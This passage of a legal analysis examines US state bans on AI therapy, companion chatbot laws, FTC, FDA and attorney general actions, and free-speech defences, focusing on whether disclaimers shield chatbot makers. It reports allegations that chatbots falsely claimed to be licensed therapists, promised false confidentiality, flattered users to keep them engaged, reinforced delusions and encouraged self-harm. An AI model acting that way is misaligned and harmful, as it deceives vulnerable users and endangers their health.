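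| **California (credentials)** | Implying that a licensed person gives the advice | Orders to stop | Licensing boards | No express right | Helps, but an AI notice helps more |
| **California (companions)** | Operating a companion | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, if greater | Injured users | Yes | None |
| **New York and Rhode Island (companions)** | Operating a companion | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general | No express right | None |

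It is unclear whether Colorado's new rule allows private lawsuits. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), a violation is a deceptive trade practice, and consumers can often sue over those. But the legislature put the rule in the part of the consumer statute that holds the state's general AI law, and only the attorney general could enforce that law in its original 2024 form.

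Oregon gives users a clearer right. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that the state's chatbot law lets them sue for statutory damages, a sum fixed by law. These matter most to someone who saw no notice but would struggle to prove a financial loss.

### Whether compliance defeats a negligence claim

As with the aspirin label, meeting a statute's requirements is normally only evidence of reasonable care, so displaying every required notice would not normally give a company a complete defense. Section 4 of the Restatement on product liability takes the same approach to defective products.

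Several of the new laws expressly preserve negligence claims. California's companion law provides that its duties are cumulative and do not relieve an operator of duties under other laws. Vermont's Act does not replace "any other statutory or common law remedies". Utah's defence for suppliers with a filed policy applies only to specified licensing violations, so it would not block a negligence claim by an injured user.

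The policy could still influence a negligence case in Utah. A supplier could use its clinical reviews and test results as evidence of care, while an injured user could use the policy to show which risks the supplier had identified and any promises it broke.

Compliance carries more weight in some states. Colorado's and Tennessee's general product liability statutes give a manufacturer that met applicable government standards a presumption in its favour, which the plaintiff can rebut. Tennessee's presumption applies only to matters the standard covers, so complying with a rule on AI notices might help a company in Tennessee defend the wording of its notice, but not a design that encouraged self-harm.

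Colorado's therapy Act protects therapists from liability for defects in AI systems and adds that "applicable consumer protection law" governs the liability of developers and deployers for those defects. A developer could argue that this excludes negligence claims. That would be a surprising result for a law meant to protect patients, and a court could read the provision to mean only that the therapist's protection does not extend to the developer.

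A company that breaks one of these laws will usually help a plaintiff's case more than obeying it would help the company's defense. Users in California can sue under the companion law itself, but they must show that the violation injured them. If the violation was a missing AI notice, the company can reply that the user already knew the companion was software. A plaintiff can much more easily link a missing crisis protocol to a death or injury during a crisis.

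Cooley warns that regulators may use even an accurate disclaimer as evidence that the company knew the law. It recommends enforcing limits through the model and content moderation instead of relying on notices alone.

### Bills that would make a notice insufficient

A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's operator liable for letting the chatbot give substantive advice that would amount to unlicensed practice of certain professions if a person gave it. Users could sue for actual damages, and the operator could not escape liability merely by telling them they were interacting with a non-human system.

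The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and New York is not among the seven states on Ruder's November list. If the bill does not pass before the legislature's two-year term ends this month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill refers to a notice that the chatbot is not human, so even if it passes, a company might argue that a fuller statement, such as "this is fiction and not medical advice", has a different effect. The user would also have to show that the chatbot's reply amounted to professional practice, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary comfort.

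Three advocacy groups have proposed a broader model for other states, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It uses much of Colorado's wording on advertising, interfaces and outputs, but omits Colorado's exemption for wellness tools that carry a notice. The bill would treat chatbots as products, let users sue over violations of its disclosure rules, and require an AI notice every hour in type at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. The notice would describe what the chatbot is, and separate rules would require companies to assess and publish the risks of emotional dependence and serious psychiatric harm.

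### Enforcement and withdrawals so far

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have announced a penalty under its AI therapy ban. Most of the bans are only a few months old, and the best-known state case, Pennsylvania's, relies on older law. The bans have still changed what companies offer.

The maker of Ash blocked its app in Illinois, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. In a message to users there, the company complained that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving the chatbots it meant to regulate free to cause harm. Earkick's maker stopped using therapeutic and medical terms to describe its chatbot. New wording may be enough under a law on claims, but it protects a developer less in Illinois because it does not change what the chatbot does.

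Utah instead made a regulatory mitigation agreement with the mental health app ElizaChat. According to Cooley, the agreement lets the company operate on agreed terms in exchange for regulatory flexibility. Such agreements let a state learn from a product's use, but officials need the time and expertise to supervise them.

### Whether bans remove help from people who have no alternative

*Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the ban could deny Nevada residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. In a Sentio University survey, 90% cited accessibility and 70% affordability as main reasons for using chatbots for therapeutic support, according to Legal Examiner's *AI Chatbots Used as Therapists, Companions*. Some critics may also suspect that the bans protect therapists as much as patients. Illinois's law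 was partly meant to protect the jobs of qualified providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

Supporters reply that a cheap substitute for therapy can be worse than none. In a statement published by the Colorado House Democrats, Judy Amabile, a state senator who sponsored Colorado's therapy Act, criticized some AI models for "claiming to offer low-cost care." In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), Representative Tina Spears similarly says that talking to a chatbot can feel like talking to a therapist, but that chatbots are not equipped to respond safely to a crisis. People with no other help are also the least likely to have someone notice when a chatbot gives bad advice.

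Both arguments have some merit, but the Illinois ban seems badly targeted. It most affects companies that openly offer treatment, including any that test their products carefully. A person in Illinois who loses access to Ash can still discuss the same problems with a general assistant. Therabot, which has better clinical evidence than most companies' products, would have no clear legal route to patients there, because the Act exempts neither clinical research nor FDA-cleared software. A later Illinois bill would create a limited research exemption.

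Rhode Island's exemptions for research and FDA-cleared tools partly address this criticism. Vermont also allows approved studies, and lets a professional prescribe or recommend an FDA-authorised product if the professional reviews and approves the services the product provides. These exceptions allow the use of tested treatments, but they do little to help people who cannot afford a professional.

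## Do consumer and medical-device regulators accept disclaimers?

The state bans on AI therapy are new, but two older kinds of law already apply to chatbots that offer help with mental distress. Consumer protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers, and medical-device law requires some health products to pass a review before sale. Under both, officials look at everything a company says and does, so a disclaimer that an app is not a therapist is only part of the evidence.

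### How deception law treats fine print

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that could affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was injured.

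The FTC and the courts judge an advertisement by its *net impression*, the overall message a reasonable consumer would take from it. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a standard example, the defendants mailed people cheques, usually for $3.50. Small print on the back disclosed that cashing the cheque meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was true, because most people would have thought they were simply receiving a cheque.

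The FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising applies the same idea to disclaimers. A disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. By that standard, "not a therapist" could reasonably qualify a slogan such as "always here to listen", which might otherwise suggest a counsellor. But it would contradict the claim that Ash is designed for therapy, and a consumer who saw both could reasonably believe the claim.

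If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC also asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The 1983 statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. For an app advertised to people with depression, the agency could ask what someone looking for relief would conclude from the ad.

In the sample case, a deception claim based on the advertising alone would be fairly weak, because the company never says or clearly implies that it provides professional treatment. A deception claim is much stronger in the variant where the chatbot says it is a licensed therapist, even if the company never intended that.

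### The "robot lawyer" order

The FTC's best-known case about an AI product marketed as a substitute for a professional is against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company said the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, and challenge speeding tickets. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

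The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, which the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025, requires it to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. It also bars the company from claiming that a product performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

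The Electronic Privacy Information Center, commenting on the draft order, wanted DoNotPay to display clear disclaimers about possible errors in its legal advice. The FTC (2025) declined to require them because it considered the ban on misleading and unsupported claims sufficient. It pointed out that the ban covers "any professional service, not just a law-related service". The agency therefore prohibited the exaggerated claim rather than letting the company keep it with a disclaimer.

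The order binds only DoNotPay, and no court ruled on the allegations, but the reasoning would apply easily to therapy. A company that advertised its chatbot as equal to a human therapist would need evidence for that claim, and a "not a therapist" notice would not provide it. Even the Therabot trial did not compare its chatbot with human therapists. *DoNotPay* has little bearing on companions whose makers promise only company and conversation, because those makers don't claim that their product equals a therapist.

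Promises of confidentiality may be easier for the FTC to challenge than claims of skill, because it can check them against the company's own records. In 2023, the agency ordered the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had shared users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Therapist characters on Character.AI made similarly doubtful promises when the consumer groups tested them.

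### The FTC and companion chatbots

The coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained to state officials about therapist characters in June 2025 and asked the FTC to investigate. It objected to the characters' false claims to be licensed and to their promises of confidentiality. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case in response.

On 11 September 2025, the FTC opened a wider study by ordering seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It explains that such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

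The study mainly concerns children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, it also asked how they use disclosures and advertising to inform users and parents. The answers could provide evidence that the user surveys lack, such as the companies' own data on whether people read their notices. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

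On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies to AI companies more generally. Under it, a developer would probably be deceiving consumers if it steered a model's answers towards aims that users do not expect. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a critical Techdirt article by Keith Fentonmiller, explains that a developer could avoid liability by "clearly and conspicuously" disclosing that its system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy. Fentonmiller doubts this would work in practice. He cites Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic viewpoint but also advertises that it tells the truth, which could leave consumers unsure what the disclosure means.

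Read broadly, the proposal could require a developer to disclose that its companion is designed to agree with users to keep them talking. But the FTC seems to have had other companies in mind. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency was warning companies that alter their models' answers to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.

In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Nothing it has announced suggests that therapy claims are a main concern.

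### Texas and Kentucky

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. Each state has its own consumer protection law, often with a test for deception similar to the federal one. Attorneys general can usually seek penalties and court orders without waiting for an injured user to sue.

Texas was the first of these states to focus on therapy. In August 2025, Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI. According to *Character flaw*, an article by the law firm McDermott, his office is examining whether the companies misled consumers by presenting chatbots that lacked proper medical training or oversight as mental health tools. Paxton also objected that the chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms let them log conversations and use the logs for advertising.

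Both companies responded by pointing to their notices. Meta said it labels its chatbots as AI and tells users that the chatbots are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said it adds further disclaimers when a user creates a character with a word such as "therapist" or "doctor" in its name. These responses would help more against a claim based only on the characters' titles than against one based on a false promise of confidentiality, which neither notice corrects. Texas had not sued either company over these claims by June 2026, and no suit appears to have followed.

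Kentucky sued Character Technologies in a state court on 8 January 2026. According to Cooley's summary, the state mainly alleges that the company preys on children and leads them to self-harm. A notice that a character is not a real therapist does not rebut that allegation, because a child could understand the notice and still come to harm. The company can cite its decision in November 2025 to stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats, but that does not excuse any earlier deception.

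The court does not appear to have ruled on Kentucky's claims. The case may matter beyond the state, because the law firm representing Kentucky helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other attorneys general would follow Kentucky's example in 2026.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

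Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT as a way to manage their healthcare, and that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

That second allegation shows how a disclaimer's location can decide a deception case. OpenAI warns users elsewhere that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and its terms say that its output does not replace professional advice, but someone who sees only a social media post has read neither. OpenAI could answer that people must open ChatGPT to use it, and that the notice on the screen then corrects any false impression. Florida could reply that the advertisement has already persuaded them to use it by then.

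Florida argues that the advertising was misleading, citing a study in which people who used AI to identify a medical condition were wrong about as often as people who relied on their own judgment. Two users in the study described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The AI advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study is useful evidence against a claim that ChatGPT can diagnose illness, but it did not test emotional support.

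The complaint contains less about therapy. It alleges that ChatGPT imitates human empathy to replace friends and other relationships, and that about half of users have turned to AI for "psychological support" in the past year. That figure comes from a survey of people who already used such chatbots and reported having a mental health condition, so it greatly overstates the share among users in general.

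Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's manner of speaking is deceptive because its first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely present the product as having human characteristics. A notice that ChatGPT is AI is a fairly direct answer to this claim, at least for adults. Florida anticipates that defense and argues that someone who knows they are talking to a machine may still believe it is aware.

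The state is seeking an order to stop these practices and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida law treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive, so OpenAI's published estimates of how many users are in distress could matter here too.

The case is still at an early stage. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request.

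### The suits of October and November 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI did not adequately disclose these risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who accused the company of causing this harm while "pretending to be their fake friend".

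These suits rely mainly on OpenAI's alleged failure to disclose dangers, and less on how it describes ChatGPT. A company can deceive people by not disclosing a danger, and a notice that says only what the product is does not disclose it. To answer the claim, OpenAI would need to show that it told users about the particular risks or that reasonable people already knew about them.

OpenAI's public response focused on young users. The company cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and said no system can be perfect. After an earlier multistate investigation became public in June, it also said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek help, including from mental health professionals, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. These referrals do not show that its advertising was accurate.

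California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court in these state cases appears to have decided whether OpenAI's notices corrected the impression its marketing allegedly created. McDermott sensibly warns companies that disclaimers "are not a safe harbor", but this is still a prediction.

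Even if the states win, injured users may gain little directly. Florida's consumer law, for example, does not cover claims for personal injury or death, so a bereaved family would still have to rely on negligence or product liability. But a finding that OpenAI misled the public could support those claims, and the documents the states obtain could help other plaintiffs.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

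The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, mitigating, curing or preventing a disease or other condition, including depression and anxiety disorders. Whether a chatbot needs the FDA's permission before sale can therefore depend on its *intended use*.

A company's own declaration does not settle whether its product is a medical device. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, intent means objective intent, which the FDA can infer from labels, advertising, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Cooley concludes that disclaimers do not change a product's status, citing *United States v. 789 Cases of Latex Surgeons' Gloves* (1992), in which a federal judge in Puerto Rico explained that a manufacturer cannot avoid device status merely by saying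 it did not intend to sell a device.

The regulation also lets the FDA consider a use that the company knows about but does not advertise. Its exception for authorised devices that health professionals use in new ways does not cover an unauthorised companion app. OpenAI's published figures on users in crisis could therefore be some evidence of intended use. They would be weak evidence alone, because a company can know that people in distress use its product without meaning to treat them, as a search engine company might.

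For the sample app, the FDA could consider the guided exercises, the memory of earlier sessions and the advertising as well as the disclaimer. The exercises matter most because the company deliberately designed them into the app. Much would depend on whether the company presents them as help with ordinary low mood or as treatment for depression.

### Where the wellness line falls

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Under its *general wellness* policy, the FDA also does not enforce device rules against low-risk products that make only wellness claims.

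Under the policy, a company may say that its product helps people relax, manage stress or sleep better, but saying that it helps treat an anxiety disorder is a medical claim. An app could offer the same breathing exercise under either description, but normally only the medical claim would lead to device review.

The FDA says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against some apps that may technically be devices. Its software guidance includes in this category apps that help people with a diagnosed condition, such as depression, maintain their coping skills, for example by suggesting a technique each day. The sample app's exercises might qualify, but its open-ended conversations probably would not.

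These rules give companies a strong incentive to avoid medical language, as Earkick's maker has done since the first state bans. Depressed users might have the same conversations with a product after its wording changes, so a wellness label can keep the product out of device review while many of its users treat it as therapy.

Labeling a product as wellness does not always keep the FDA from treating it as a medical device. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers, about a blood pressure feature that the company had described as wellness. The FDA reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high blood pressure. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that scored a user's answers on a standard depression questionnaire might be a medical device whatever its maker called it. However, the FDA relaxed its policy on wearables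 in January 2026, so companies cannot assume that the boundary between wellness products and medical devices will stay the same.

Openly offering a chatbot as treatment can be expensive. The health news site STAT reported in 2025 that Woebot's founder attributed the chatbot's closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. A company that runs clinical trials and seeks authorisation competes with general assistants that make no medical claims and face no review. Cooley observes that state attorneys general have so far done more than the FDA to enforce the law against chatbot companies.

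### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any. Its staff asked the committee to consider a hypothetical product, a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who does not want to see a therapist. They then asked about a version sold without a prescription, one that could diagnose users by itself, and one for children.

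Committee members thought such devices could help people who cannot get care, but they wanted good clinical evidence before release and continued monitoring afterwards. They were concerned about how a device would recognise a suicidal user and bring in a human, and they were more cautious about use by children and use without a clinician. Their advice does not bind the FDA.

The committee was discussing products whose makers accept that they sell a treatment. Its advice may still be useful in court, because it describes safeguards that experts considered necessary for a chatbot that treats depression. A plaintiff could argue that a companion that does much the same thing needs similar safeguards. The company would answer that it never offered to treat anyone, and the court would again have to compare the company's disclaimer with its conduct.

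### Whether wellness status affects a lawsuit

A company usually decides for itself to call its app a wellness product. The FDA has not tested the app or found it safe, so the classification is poor evidence of reasonable care. It also concerns whether the app needs review before sale, which is a separate issue from negligence. A product can be exempt from review, as many household goods are, and still be carelessly designed.

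Proving that the company chose the wrong category also does little to help an injured user. Federal law leaves enforcement of the device statute to the government, so a user cannot sue simply because an app lacked the FDA's permission. The same facts, such as advertising that shows the company intended the app to treat depression, may still support a negligence claim or weaken a waiver under state law.

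Wellness status may leave a company more exposed to state injury claims than passing the FDA's strictest form of review would. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many of these claims over devices that have passed that review. The Court had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the more common clearance process, which mainly compares a device with one already on the market, generally does not have that effect. A companion app that has been through neither process cannot use the *Riegel* defence.

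Makers of prescription devices also have an advantage in failure-to-warn cases. In most states, they can meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. The maker of a wellness app has no doctor to inform, so any warning has to reach the user directly.

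## Can free-speech or federal law defeat these claims?

A company can also raise defenses unrelated to its disclaimers. The most serious is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits how far courts and legislatures can restrict speech. It threatens the state bans on AI therapy more than it threatens negligence claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, so it probably helps a chatbot company only with text that users wrote. Congress can also *preempt*, or override, state law, but it had not done so for the state chatbot laws by early December 2026.

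### The argument that chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment applies to private lawsuits as well as to statutes, because a court that awards damages uses state power. Character Technologies relied on this principle when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), the company argued that Megan Garcia was attacking expressive content, which the Constitution protects unless it falls into a narrow category such as incitement or obscenity. It also argued that users have a right to receive the chatbot's output, and that the court order Garcia wanted would change how the characters talked to everyone.

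The argument about listeners' rights lets a court avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its creators, because the people who read the replies have constitutional rights even though the chatbot has none. Goldman thinks the defendants gave up some of their best arguments with this strategy, since they never claimed to be publishing the replies themselves. It also left them defending the rights of a listener who had allegedly become addicted to the replies.

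Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not ready to treat the output as speech at that stage. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. Goldman replies that stringing words together is what speech is. FIRE, the free-speech group that supported an appeal, compares AI output to expression that people create with any other tool. Goldman and FIRE are probably right that the output is speech, because users read the replies as language and respond to their meaning. But that does not decide the case, because courts award damages for fraud and defamation, which are also made of words.

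OpenAI faces the same dispute in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. The widow of one victim argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the argument.

### What courts decided about games, books and films

Courts have usually rejected negligence claims over what media companies publish. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. However, the court suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

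In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued companies whose video games, film and websites had allegedly influenced the 14-year-old gunman. Another federal appeals court rejected the claims, mainly because it considered the shooting unforeseeable, and warned that liability for the ideas in such works would raise constitutional problems. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court confirmed that video games are protected speech even though players take part in the story.

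More recently, an Illinois court extended this reasoning to addiction in *Angelilli v. Activision*, rejecting claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. In a passage Goldman quotes, the court said that free-speech protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". Conway did not discuss that decision in *Garcia*.

First Amendment protection has limits. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road. California's Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station for the driver's death and gave its free-speech defence little weight. *Weirum* matters for the cases against OpenAI because it comes from the state's highest court and concerns words that created a foreseeable physical danger.

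Some courts have also allowed criminal punishment for pressing a person to die by suicide. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction over calls and texts to her boyfriend. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled more narrowly that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide, but not merely for encouraging or advising it. Both defendants had acted deliberately, whereas a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a chatbot company intended anyone's death.

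A companion also differs from a book or film because it responds to a particular person, a distinction that mattered in *McCollum*, the case over Ozzy Osbourne's records. A user may have told the chatbot exactly what they are planning, while a mushroom guide's author cannot know that a particular reader is about to eat the wrong mushroom.

### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can reduce the free-speech problem by suing over an app's features instead of its replies, a distinction Conway drew in *Garcia*. In May 2025, Goldman doubted that courts could constitutionally require one such feature, age checks. About a month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision shows that age checks are sometimes constitutional, but it does not settle whether a state can require them for chatbots, because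 the Texas law covers sexual material that states may keep from children.

The distinction between design and speech is hardest to maintain when a plaintiff claims that a chatbot was too agreeable. A jury would have to read the replies to judge that, and an order to make the chatbot less agreeable would change what it tells people. The plaintiff could answer that the company was not expressing any opinion when its model endorsed a user's delusion. Disclaimers may even help the plaintiff, because a company that tells users to treat every reply as fiction, or not to rely on it, will find it harder to present those replies as its own message.

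### *Chiles v. Salazar*

The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on therapy and speech concerned a human counsellor, Kaley Chiles, who is licensed in Colorado and treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allows them to support a client who is exploring an identity or going through a gender transition. Chiles argued that the law violated her freedom of speech, and on 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court (2026) agreed by eight votes to one.

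Colorado argued that its law regulated treatment, but Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it treatment. Because the law allowed Chiles to express one view to her clients and not the other, the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. The Court sent the case back without striking down the law, but SCOTUSblog reports that it strongly hinted the law would fail.

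Part of the opinion should reassure people who bring negligence claims. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, which also penalise bad advice. Gorsuch pointed out that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and reasoned that such demanding requirements can leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado could fine Chiles or take away her licence without showing that she had harmed anyone. A user suing a chatbot company in negligence, like a malpractice plaintiff, has to prove breach, causation and damage. The Court's reasoning therefore gives judges a way to allow such claims even if they accept that chatbot output is speech, though the Court did not hold that every such claim is constitutional.

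The opinion is less helpful to states that want to regulate therapeutic conversation. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not the views its members may express. He added that the first state law licensing counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, which is too recent to establish a long tradition.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without favouring one view of it would raise "a different and more difficult question", because it may carry little risk of censorship. Justice Jackson dissented, warning that the decision could weaken states' power to regulate medical care. Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, shares that concern and argues in *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections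 weaken* (2026) that the Court has put many laws protecting patients at risk.

### The telehealth decision

A federal appeals court soon considered the kind of law Kagan had described. New Jersey requires doctors to hold a state licence to treat patients there by video. A cancer doctor in Massachusetts and a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh wanted to advise New Jersey patients without one. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them on 31 August 2026.

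In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), Judge Hardiman accepted most of the doctors' argument. He wrote that medical advice is speech and that the licence rule restricts it because of its content, since giving a diagnosis triggers the rule. But he declined to apply strict scrutiny because medical licensing has a long history. England had it by 1518, and every American state had adopted it by 1898. The laws have long applied even to people who only give advice. Hardiman's examples include a New Jersey food-store owner whom a court found to have practised medicine by diagnosing people's ailments.

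The rule also survived *intermediate scrutiny*, a less demanding test under which a law may not burden substantially more speech than it needs to. The doctors themselves said a New Jersey licence cost about $550 in fees and took three months on average to obtain. Hardiman considered the extra burden too slight to matter.

This decision helps Pennsylvania in its case against Character Technologies, although the state's own courts do not have to follow it. The State Board of Medicine is enforcing a traditional medical licensing law. Hardiman also explained that unlicensed people can take part in public debate about medicine but cannot diagnose or advise individual patients. A character that told one user what illness they had and which drug to take would be giving the kind of individual diagnosis and advice that is forbidden.

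### Whether the AI therapy bans would survive

Illinois and other states ban companies from offering therapy without a professional, whatever the chatbot would advise, so the bans do not favour one view over another. That makes them easier to defend than Colorado's law, but they differ from New Jersey's rule in two ways that could matter.

Counselling has been a licensed profession for much less time than medicine, as Gorsuch pointed out. The burden in Illinois is also heavier than in *MacDonald*. The doctors in that case could get a licence by paying a fee and completing some paperwork, but a chatbot cannot get one, and Illinois forbids licensed therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with their clients. A company could therefore argue that the state has banned a type of conversation rather than set qualifications for it. It could cite Utah's conditions for mental health chatbots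 as a less restrictive way to protect users. It could also cite the law's aim of protecting therapists' jobs, which appears in the state's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

Illinois could reply that it regulates the sale of a service and leaves people free to discuss their problems with a general assistant. It could also cite *Brokamp v. James* (2023), in which the Second Circuit rejected a challenge to New York's licensing law for mental health counsellors. According to Hardiman, the court treated that law as content-neutral because it depended on a conversation's therapeutic purpose, not its subject. Illinois also defines therapy by its purpose. But *Brokamp* predates *Chiles*, and another court might now consider its reasoning too close to the relabelling that the Supreme Court rejected.

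Laws against false claims are much safer from free-speech challenges, because the First Amendment has never protected fraud. Tennessee can forbid a company from advertising its chatbot as a qualified therapist without restricting honest conversation about depression. Such a law raises a free-speech problem only if a state applies it to characters that everyone understands to be fictional.

Companies have already begun to use *Chiles* against other AI laws. In April 2026, xAI sued over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint. Colorado repealed those provisions in May, so the suit may never produce a ruling. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) nevertheless describes the suit as a blueprint for similar challenges. No company appears to have brought such a challenge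 against an AI therapy ban.

### Whether a state can require a notice

A law that requires a notice raises a separate free-speech problem because it forces a company to say something. Courts are more lenient if the law requires only factual, uncontroversial information in *commercial speech*, such as advertising, and Gorsuch confirmed that exception in *Chiles*. A notice that a companion is AI should qualify, since nobody disputes the fact and the company is selling the product.

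Laws that require notices about licences are open to free-speech challenges. California required unlicensed pregnancy centres to disclose that they had no licensed medical provider. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. California had shown only a hypothetical risk that people would be misled, and the law could have forced a centre to add a 29-word statement, in as many as 13 languages, to a two-word billboard.

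States could defend a "not a therapist" notice with better evidence than California had in *NIFLA*, because journalists, consumer groups and a state investigator have recorded chatbots claiming to hold licences. A line of text on a screen is also a smaller burden than the notice in that case. The large hourly notice in the three advocacy groups' model bill would be easier to challenge.

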